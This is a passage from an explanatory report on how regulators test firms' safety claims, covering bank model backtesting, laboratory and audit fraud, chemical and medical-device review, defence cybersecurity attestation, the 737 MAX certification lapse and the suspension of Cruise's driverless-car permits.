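A firm can also design a product so that its safety depends less on a low failure rate. SAE International, an engineering standards body, now holds that nobody can reliably prevent thermal runaway in a lithium-ion battery but that designers can limit its effects. Designing to limit the effects also makes testing more informative, because an engineer can set off a runaway on purpose instead of waiting for one.

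Suppose cells vent at the rate seen by January 2014, three times in 250,000 hours, and the goal is less than one dangerous fire in a billion hours. The enclosure can then fail at most once in 12,000 ventings. Showing this by testing alone would take about 36,000 successful trials. That is still impractical, but a limit of one failure in 12,000 is much closer to what a few dozen harsh tests and a generous safety margin in the steel could support.

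### Checking a firm's forecasts

A regulator can check a firm's model by comparing its predictions with what happens, provided the events are common enough. Banking supervisors have done this since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. A bank gains from a low estimate because it can hold less capital.

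Each day the bank uses its model to estimate a loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day is an "exception". Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. In 1996 the Committee divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and the supervisor normally takes no action. Five to nine is yellow, and the bank usually has to hold more capital unless it can explain the result. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The multiplier in the 1996 capital formula rose from 3 in the green zone to 4 in the red.

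The binomial distribution gives the chance that a model lands in each zone:

| True chance of an exception each day | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

An accurate model has about a one-in-nine chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, which is why regulators ask questions before imposing penalties in the yellow zone. An accurate model hardly ever lands in the red zone, but a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still gets a green result 44% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. Only more data would reduce both errors. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count as one exception.

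Evidence on how honestly banks used their models is mixed. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, found that the forecasts of six large American banks tended to be too cautious. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell, which suggests that they had understated their risk when they most needed capital. Turbulent markets also cause exceptions, but the pattern was consistent with the incentives that the Basel penalties create. An assessor should therefore check a firm's numbers most closely when bad ones would do the firm the most harm.

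The Basel method works because banks make a forecast every trading day and can't choose what the market does next. The method can't directly test a claim about events that happen once in 10 million hours. But a firm that understands its product should be able to predict more common events, such as how many cells will show a voltage fault in the first year. If those predictions are badly wrong, the firm's estimate for the rare event deserves little trust.

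### Questions to ask of any number

An assessor can put these questions to the firm without being an expert in its technology:

- **What does the number count?** "One in 10 million" could refer to a cell, a battery or an aircraft, and to smoke or to fire. The firm should state the event and the unit of exposure.
- **How many failures did the firm observe, and in how much use?** If the answer is none, divide three by the number of trials or hours and compare the result with the claim.
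- **How would the firm have heard about a failure?** Ask who had to report it and whether they had any reason not to.
- **How does the test differ from real use?** Ask for a written list of the differences, with the reason why each one doesn't matter. A missing ground wire would have appeared on such a list.
- **Which results did the firm leave out?** These include failures of earlier versions, tests that it stopped early, and tests with no surviving records.
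- **What confidence level did it use?** Ask for the figure at 95% as well.
- **Which assumption matters most, and what happens if it is wrong?** If the answer is a disaster, the firm needs strong evidence for the assumption or a design that copes without it.
- **Did the firm know the pass mark before it calculated the number?** It usually did, and there is nothing improper about that. But a result that only just passes calls for a closer look at each choice that lowered it.
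- **What would show that the number is wrong, and how soon?** The firm should say in advance how many events in the first year would make it withdraw the claim. For Boeing's battery, one venting in the first 52,000 hours would have been a strong warning, since the claim gave it a chance of only about 1 in 200.

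## Checking that the documents are true

An assessor's calculations are worthless if someone invented the numbers. Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery was badly wrong, but it was based on data from real battery cells. By contrast, American regulators discovered in the 1970s that many of the animal tests they had relied on had not happened as described.

### Invented animal tests

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers, who sent the results to the FDA and the EPA as evidence of safety. It was the largest private laboratory in the country. According to *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023), it conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all such tests.

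In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, became suspicious of one of IBT's rat studies, and inspectors went to the laboratory. In one room a faulty watering system had soaked the cages, and many animals had died. Staff had written "TBD" beside some of them, meaning "too badly decomposed" to examine. They had also replaced dead animals without recording it and reported the results of examinations that nobody carried out, practices that could make a lethal chemical look harmless.

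The finished reports contained ordinary tables, so a reviewer could find the fraud only by comparing the tables with the laboratory's original records. IBT's customers had little reason to make that comparison. The chemical company Monsanto hoped new tests would find a higher "no effect" level for its PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. By 1973 it credited its animal studies with persuading government agencies to let some uses of PCBs continue. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT managers, one of whom had also worked for Monsanto.

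The FDA looked at other laboratories and found similar problems, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. Its rules on Good Laboratory Practice took effect in June 1979, and the EPA (1983) set matching ones for tests of pesticides and toxic substances. The rules cover how a laboratory works and keeps its records:

- The laboratory must keep the raw data, such as notebooks, instrument printouts and tissue samples. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible, give a reason, and sign and date the change.
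- One named scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study.
- A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work while it is going on and reports to management.
- Government inspectors may enter the laboratory and compare a report with the raw data.

To fake a study under these rules, a laboratory has to invent thousands of weighings, feeding logs and signatures that agree with one another and with its records of how many animals it bought. An inspector doesn't need to check them all. If 10% of the entries are false, and the original records would expose them, the chance that 30 randomly chosen entries include at least one false one is

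1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

An assessor in any field can do the same by picking a few figures from the firm's summary and asking for the record behind each. The 787's suppliers would have failed this check because they had no records of some of the nail tests they described.

Good Laboratory Practice does much less to prevent poor study design. A laboratory can follow every rule while testing too few animals, or a species that the chemical doesn't affect. Some scientists have criticised regulators for preferring industry studies that follow the rules over university studies that don't, because the rules ensure honest records but not sensitive tests. Inspectors also have to enforce the rules, so the EPA still inspects laboratories and audits their data.

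### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

Regulators with few inspectors often require firms to hire an outside auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state's pollution control board could close a factory that exceeded pollution limits, so factories wanted low readings. An auditor who reported high ones risked losing the work.

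Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on this system. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
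2. A central pool of money paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. A second team visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Repeat measurements at factories in both groups showed how truthful the auditors had been. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Honest readings rarely cluster there, so an assessor who can't repeat any measurements can still look for this pattern as a sign of false reporting.

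Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that did not choose or pay them. Their reporting therefore depended on the arrangement and not just on their honesty.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, a modest average effect that came mostly from the worst polluters. This is stronger evidence than most regulators have for any of their methods, because randomly assigning factories to the two groups rules out the other explanations that complicate studies of food safety rules or safety cases. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

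The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The repeat measurements may have been essential. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again in an afternoon, but it can't easily repeat a two-year animal study or a judgement about whether a safety argument is sound. Anyone copying the scheme, for instance to audit AI developers, needs to decide what the second team would measure.

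### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. EU law required a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, to examine the implant's design and PIP's quality system. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to do this.

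TÜV Rheinland visited regularly but told PIP when it was coming. PIP's founder later told the police that staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before each visit. According to FDAnews, notified bodies were allowed to make unannounced visits before the scandal but did not routinely make them.

The warning came from other sources. *Situation update of the controls regarding the poly implant prothèse company* (2020), by the French medicines agency ANSM, recounts that reports of problems with the implants rose relative to sales in 2008, a surgeon raised the alarm, and someone denounced the company. Officials summoned PIP, found some of its answers inconsistent, and discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. By September 2013, 16,426 women had had their implants removed, according to Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013).

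Patients then sued the certifier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). They had to act, however, if they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland stresses in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. Civil cases over whether it had been negligent went on for years, and French courts reached conflicting decisions.

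The business records might have exposed the fraud early. A company that sells 1,000 implants of 300 grams each must have bought about 300 kilograms of gel. If its invoices show only 100 kilograms of the approved gel, the rest came from somewhere else. An inspector can make this comparison without opening an implant or knowing chemistry.

PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whereas the auditors in Gujarat wrote down false readings themselves. Having an independent party pay TÜV Rheinland would have removed its reason to be lenient, but PIP would still have hidden its industrial silicone before announced visits. The EU's 2013 reforms therefore focused on the visits, requiring notified bodies to carry out random unannounced factory audits and check whether manufacturers had substituted or adulterated their raw materials. A 2017 regulation required an unannounced audit at least once every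 five years. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

### Checking a sample of chemical files

Missing evidence is more common than fraud. Under REACH, an EU law that took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration file contains the company's own data on hazards and safe use, and larger quantities require more tests. ECHA checks that every new file is complete, but examines the quality of the contents in only a sample of files.

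ECHA evaluated 1,952 registrations between 2008 and 2017 and found important safety information missing in the "vast majority", mostly on long-term effects such as harm to unborn children or genetic damage, according to the Food Packaging Forum. ECHA made 168 requests for more data from 183 checks in 2016, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2017 it asked for more data in 151 of 222 cases. Companies often used results from a similar chemical instead of doing their own test, without showing that the two chemicals were similar enough. Makers of medical devices face the same question of similarity when they choose a predicate.

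These figures overstate the problem across all files, because ECHA chooses files it suspects have gaps. The Food Packaging Forum also reports a study in which two German agencies looked at high-volume chemicals more generally and found that only 31% had compliant registrations. An agency that targets its checks finds more faults for the same effort, but it also needs a random sample to know how common faults are.

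For its first decade, ECHA had to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. That gave companies little reason to pay for an expensive study. Suppose a study costs €200,000 and the only consequence of leaving it out is that ECHA may later order the company to do it. With a 5% chance of a check, the company expects to pay

0.05 × €200,000 = €10,000.

If the chance of being checked rises to 20%, the expected cost is €40,000, still far less than doing the study at the start. A fine would have to be at least €800,000 at that rate of checking, or €3.8 million at the old rate, to make honesty cheaper.

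In June 2019 ECHA and the European Commission announced a plan to raise the minimum share of registrations to be checked from 5% to 20%. ECHA estimated that this would cover about 30% of all registered substances, according to its announcement, reproduced in ALTEX (2019). ECHA also increased its checking. In 2023 it carried out 301 checks covering more than 1,750 registrations, according to JD Supra, and by the end of that year it had checked over a fifth of the full registrations.

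The files ECHA selects still have gaps. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks led to 208 requests for data. ECHA received 241 replies to these and earlier requests and judged 70% sufficient. It asked national authorities to take enforcement action over the rest, since it can't punish companies itself.

The Commission had planned to revise REACH, including by making it easier to cancel the registrations of companies with deficient files. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission said in April 2026 that it would not pursue the revision during its current term and would concentrate on simplifying the rules and enforcing them against non-compliant imports.

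### What American defence contractors said about their security

The Pentagon has a technical standard for how its contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The standard, NIST SP 800-171 from the US standards institute, lists 110 security controls, such as restricting who can log in and keeping records of activity. An assessor can check these one by one, which is much easier than deciding whether a firm's security is "reasonable". But for years the Pentagon mostly took its contractors' word that they had put the controls in place.

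Audits by the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, gave reasons to doubt contractors' attestations. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found weaknesses in their controls. A 2022 audit of ten universities and other research contractors found that five had no automatic restrictions on removable media such as USB drives, four left unused accounts active and two did not encrypt their workstations. The office traced these problems to contracting officers who had not verified that the contractors complied. The audits show that some attestations were false or mistaken, but not how common this was, because both samples were small and the nine contractors in the first audit were not a statistical sample of the 12,075 with large contracts.

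The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that adds outside assessment to the existing standard. In its first phase, which began in November 2025, most contractors still assess themselves and submit a score of up to 110. The second phase would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an accredited company every three years. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected 35% of its industrial base to need an outside assessment at Level 2, and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level.

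The second phase was due to start on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration had estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Companies must still assess themselves, and the government still carries out some assessments.

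In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half of those who replied to its request for comments supported the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) also reports her objection that an assessment describes a contractor's security only on the day it takes place. This is a fair criticism of a check every three years, but it applies equally to a self-assessment.

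The cost argument is harder to judge. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on press reports of internal summaries of 997 responses, says contractors often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion over which information they had to protect. Contractors would have most of these expenses even without assessments, because their contracts already require the controls. Some also objected to the assessors' fees. The Pentagon's task force discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form but had not announced a new date by the end of October. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes its proposals as short- and medium-term steps.

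Self-assessment can go wrong even when nobody means to deceive. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits CMMC's assessors, admitted that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" that later outside reviews supplied. It said security staff are reluctant to report gaps to managers who may see the gaps as poor performance. Although the Cyber AB has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessment, this admission is unflattering to it. In a survey that MeriTalk reported in 2026, 63% of the contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. The others had presumably judged themselves ready, and nearly all the contractors had paid for help to prepare.

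Outside assessment also has weaknesses. The contractor chooses and pays its assessor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. In 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that the Cyber AB authorised only qualified assessors. By August 2026 only about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates, although the Pentagon had expected more than 70,000 to need one.

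### Making a false statement expensive

A regulator that relies on self-attestation can still punish a firm whose statement is false. In the United States, the main law for this is the False Claims Act of 1863. It covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment by the federal government. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a statement without checking it can be liable. The firm can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim.

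The Act also gives insiders a financial reason to speak up. A private person may sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. An employee may know that a documented security programme was never carried out, which an outside auditor might take months to discover.

Illumina, an American maker of machines that read DNA, settled a case of this kind in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that between February 2016 and September 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. It also alleges that Illumina falsely claimed its software met recognised security standards. The government did not have to show that anyone had hacked a machine, because in its view the agencies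 had not received what they paid for.

The case began with Illumina's former director of platform management, who received $1.9 million of the $9.8 million settlement, according to Alston & Bird. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. No court decided whether the company's statements were false.

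Defence contractors face the same law when they submit a security score. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, a blog post from a security software company, describes a $507,144 settlement in June 2026 after a government audit found a contractor's security far worse than its score. The Cyber AB argues that years of poor compliance show that the threat of such cases does not work. The threat may deter some firms, but those that expect neither an audit nor a whistleblower have little to fear.

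The threat works best against specific statements. A court can establish whether a company's laptops were encrypted when it said they were, but will struggle to show that "we take appropriate measures" is a lie. A good-faith mistake is not fraud. The Act also covers only claims on federal money, so it gives no remedy when a firm misleads a regulator about a product it sells to the public. An agency that wants to rely on self-attestation should therefore ask for precise statements and name the person who must sign them, as Good Laboratory Practice rules do with the study director.

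### When a missing standard brings in an outside assessor

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, manufacturers may assess most products themselves and sign a declaration, whether or not a standard exists. The most sensitive products, such as firewalls and smart cards, generally need an outside assessment or a European security certificate.

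The Act has a special rule for a middle group of products that includes password managers, web browsers, operating systems, home routers and smart door locks. The manufacturer of such a product may assess it itself only if it has fully applied a harmonised standard, common specifications adopted by the Commission, or a suitable European certification scheme. If none of these exists, or if the manufacturer has applied one only in part, a notified body must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system for the requirements that remain uncovered. Free and open-source software is exempt from this rule if its makers publish the technical documentation.

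For example, a firm that makes a smart lock can declare that the lock complies without outside review once a suitable standard exists and the firm has followed all of it. If the standard leaves out how the lock should receive security updates, the firm needs a notified body to assess that part. The notified body has to read the firm's safety argument before the lock goes on sale, whereas under most EU product laws an authority may never read the argument of a firm that had no standard to follow.

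The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027 under the text adopted in 2024. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for 41 standards. Two general standards, on secure design and on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 30 August 2026, and those on particular types of product by 30 October 2026. The remaining general standards are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the duties begin, so the set was still incomplete in December 2026, as planned. Finished standards must then wait to be cited in the Official Journal. If they come late, as those for the AI Act did, many manufacturers will need a notified body at the same time.

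The rule gives manufacturers a reason to help finish the standards, since they could then assess themselves, which is cheaper. It also sends the hardest cases to people who know more about security than a market inspector does. But the notified body has no agreed benchmark either, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it, as PIP did.

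## Approving, refusing and reopening the decision

An assessor is seldom fully convinced, even after checking the argument, the numbers and the documents. The assessor can then ask the firm for more evidence, approve the product with limits, approve it for a fixed time, or refuse.

### Four possible decisions

Asking for more evidence makes sense when a particular test could change the decision and the firm can carry it out soon. The assessor should state in advance what result would be enough, or the requests may go on for years.

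Limits suit a product whose danger depends on how or where people use it. For example, a regulator might allow a new infusion pump only on wards with trained staff. The limit has to address the hazard in doubt, and someone has to be able to check that the firm keeps to it. The FDA's special controls work similarly, but they apply to a whole type of device.

A fixed term is useful when the missing evidence can come only from use, because the firm has to make its case again when the term ends. This works only if the approval lapses at that point. An expired American discharge permit, for example, usually stays in force if its holder has applied for a new one and the agency hasn't acted. Merrimack Station's permit expired in 1997 but remained in force until EPA replaced it in 2020.

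Refusal is the right choice when the possible harm is severe and no restriction would contain it. But it also leaves people using older products that may be more dangerous.

A rough calculation can help the assessor choose. Suppose a pump will be on sale for five years. It would bring benefits worth $4 million a year if it is safe and do $30 million of harm a year if it isn't, and the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. If nobody would notice the harm, outright approval is worth

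5 × (0.9 × $4m − 0.1 × $30m) = $3 million.

A six-month test that reveals the truth would leave 4.5 years of sales, and only if the pump is safe:

4.5 × 0.9 × $4m = $16.2 million, less the cost of the test.

The assessor could instead let a tenth of hospitals use the pump for a year and monitor the results. If that year also reveals whether the pump is dangerous, limited approval is worth about $14.5 million. The test is better if it costs little, but if it took two years, its value would drop to $10.8 million and limited approval would be the better choice. The figures are invented, but they show why an assessor should ask how soon each option would expose a dangerous product.

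### What happens if the agency does nothing

The outcome also depends on what happens if the assessor hasn't decided by the deadline. Congress reversed this default for new chemicals in 2016, so outcomes before and after the change can be compared.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production (U.S. Code, 2011). If EPA took no action in that time, the firm could go ahead. EPA could restrict a chemical for lack of data only if it also found that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might be exposed to substantial amounts.

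Firms did not have to test a chemical before submitting it to EPA. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took over a year, and a bad result would have given EPA grounds to act. Because it had so little test data, EPA predicted a chemical's toxicity mainly from that of molecules with a similar structure. A 2001 study of polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries found EPA's models highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for the growth of algae.

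Under the current U.S. Code, a firm may not start until EPA has made a finding. If EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, the firm may go ahead. If the information is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against such a risk. EPA can extend the 90-day review period by up to 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it normally has to refund the firm's fee, but it must still decide and the firm must still wait.

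Outcomes changed a great deal after 2016. Before then, EPA dropped about 80% of submissions from review and let the chemicals go to market. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* list 40,151 premanufacture notices since 1979. EPA negotiated restrictions through 1,729 consent orders, equal to about 4% of the notices, and firms withdrew another 5% when EPA was about to act. EPA also made rules on new uses for 1,557 other chemicals.

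EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* cover 2,267 notices that it completed between June 2016 and April 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Barred, in some cases until the firm does more testing | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the firm | 466 | 21% |

Outright refusal remains rare, and a court later cancelled nine of the 23 bars. The withdrawals suggest that the number of refusals understates how often firms fail, although some firms may have withdrawn for commercial reasons or because they were tired of waiting. The figures also don't measure whether fewer people were harmed, since a restriction on a harmless chemical counts the same as one on a poison.

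The new default requires EPA to make a finding but leaves it wide discretion over what to find. Under the same law, EPA allowed 66% of completed notices without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 but only 14% in 2023. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports only 13 findings of "not likely" risk in the first half of 2026. In every other completed review, EPA found that the chemical or new use might pose an unreasonable risk.

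### The price of waiting

When EPA is short of staff, chemicals now wait for review, whereas under the old default they went through unexamined. EPA estimates that the 2016 law increased its workload about fivefold. GAO found that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time for reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022.

The queue has hardly shrunk since. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a count by the industry's trade group, the American Chemistry Council, reports that 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review in late May 2026 were past the deadline and that 307 had been waiting for more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond put the whole backlog, including applications for exemptions, at 571 in June, down from 584 in January. EPA isn't responsible for all of the delay, since 136 of the 427 notices pending in April 2025 were waiting for the firm to send information or sign an order.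 But EPA completed only 216 notices in fiscal year 2024, and at that rate clearing 427 would take about two years.

Waiting can also harm the public. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* warns that delays could favour existing chemicals over new ones that might be safer. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of them.

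Firms are also submitting fewer new chemicals for review. EPA received 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2015 and 167 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council links the fall to uncertainty about how long reviews would take under the amended law. That uncertainty probably explains part of the fall, but notices fell most steeply between fiscal years 2018 and 2019, when EPA raised its standard fee from $2,500 to $16,000.

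The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* suggest that Congress consider "deemed approvals where the Agency fails to act". This would restore the old default for late reviews. It would press EPA to decide, but unexamined chemicals would again reach the market when EPA was short of reviewers, and firms would have little reason to answer its questions quickly. The Chamber also suggests a final date by which EPA must decide on whatever evidence it has. This would shorten the queue while still requiring EPA to make a finding, and EPA could refuse or restrict a chemical if the firm had not supplied enough evidence.

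Congress has not chosen between them. A House draft in January 2026 would have made it harder for EPA to request more time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). A Senate draft in February would have extended EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*). With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fee authority only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). In November, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not change the law's substance (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

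### Renewing an offshore safety case

Products and their uses change after approval, and the 1976 chemicals law dealt with this badly. A firm could tell EPA that it planned to make a small amount of a chemical for one use, then make far more for other uses without a new notice, unless EPA had made a special rule for that chemical. EPA made such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

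Offshore regulators require operators to revisit their safety cases. British operators originally had to resubmit theirs every three years. Since 2005 they have had to review them thoroughly at least every five years and send HSE a summary. This saves work for both sides but leaves more of the judgement to the operator.

Australia still requires operators of offshore platforms to submit a revised safety case every five years. The regulator, NOPSEMA, must accept the first case before a platform operates. Regulations made in 2024 clarified that the five years run from the day NOPSEMA first accepted the case, even if the operator has revised it since, according to an explanatory statement by the Australian Government (2024). Otherwise an operator could postpone the full revision indefinitely by making small ones.

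If something important changes at a random moment in a five-year revision cycle, the next scheduled revision is two and a half years away on average. The 2024 regulations therefore also require a revision when a platform loses or removes a control measure listed as critical in its safety case, such as a system for shutting off gas. This rule works only if the operator listed the right controls in the original case and reports losing one.

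Most of the safety cases NOPSEMA handles are revisions. Its *Annual Data Tables* (2026) list 752 revisions and 138 new safety cases between 2016 and 2025. Operators can't treat acceptance as a formality. In the first quarter of 2025, NOPSEMA accepted 82% of the 68 submissions it finished assessing and turned down about 12. These 68 included environmental plans and other submissions as well as safety cases, and the 82% includes submissions accepted with conditions.

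### The 737 MAX and the assessment that fell behind

A firm can also change a product while the regulator is still reviewing it. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, an airliner with larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Both the wing's angle to the airflow and the force of the turn had to be high, and the software could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where moving the tail has less effect, so Boeing removed the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

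After these changes, one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. The software could also activate again after the pilots corrected it. The tail could tilt slightly less than 5 degrees in the direction MCAS moved it, so two activations that the pilots failed to counter would take it to its limit.

The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still gave the figure as 0.6 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. Those officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had considered the stronger version internally, but assumed that pilots would recognise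 a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In the revised design, MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots.

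Boeing's key assumption about the 787 battery was wrong from the start. The early assessment of MCAS may have been reasonable for the version it described, but the FAA was certifying a different version. An assessor can guard against such changes by recording the few values an approval depends on and making the approval lapse if any of them changes. For MCAS, the 0.6-degree limit would have been an obvious value to record. Just before approving, the assessor should also ask for a list of every change since the safety assessment and send it to everyone who relied on that assessment. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that act without a command from the pilots, including how those systems can fail.

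### Agreeing on changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A new review for every change would be impractical for frequently updated software. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

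The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the specific changes that the firm intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the firm will release the update and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

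Suppose a hospital monitor uses software to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. The plan might let the firm retrain the software on new data to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 95% of real emergencies in a fresh set of patients. If an update detects only 93%, the firm may not release it. The firm needs a new review to sell the monitor for home use, because the plan cannot cover a change in what the device is for.

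Under such a plan, Boeing could have adjusted MCAS freely up to 0.6 degrees, but going to 2.5 degrees would have required another review. The limits are useful because the firm and the regulator set them before anyone has a schedule or sales target that depends on a particular change.

The FDA doesn't examine each update before release, so a weak test in the plan will affect every update. Repeated attempts are one danger. If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the firm tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is

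1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The plan should therefore require the firm to record every attempt, including failures, and to limit how many it makes. When another firm uses a device with such a plan as its predicate, Congress requires it to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since updated.

### Withdrawing approval when trust is gone

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023, partly because the company had failed to disclose information to officials. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had been running a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

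Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble. They did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The law firm found no proof of a plan to mislead officials, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

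The DMV suspended the permits indefinitely on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second reason matters more for a regulator that relies on a firm's own documents. The crash revealed one fault, and Cruise soon recalled 950 cars to fix it with new software. But the DMV also depended on Cruise's accounts of every other crash, and it could no longer assume they were complete.

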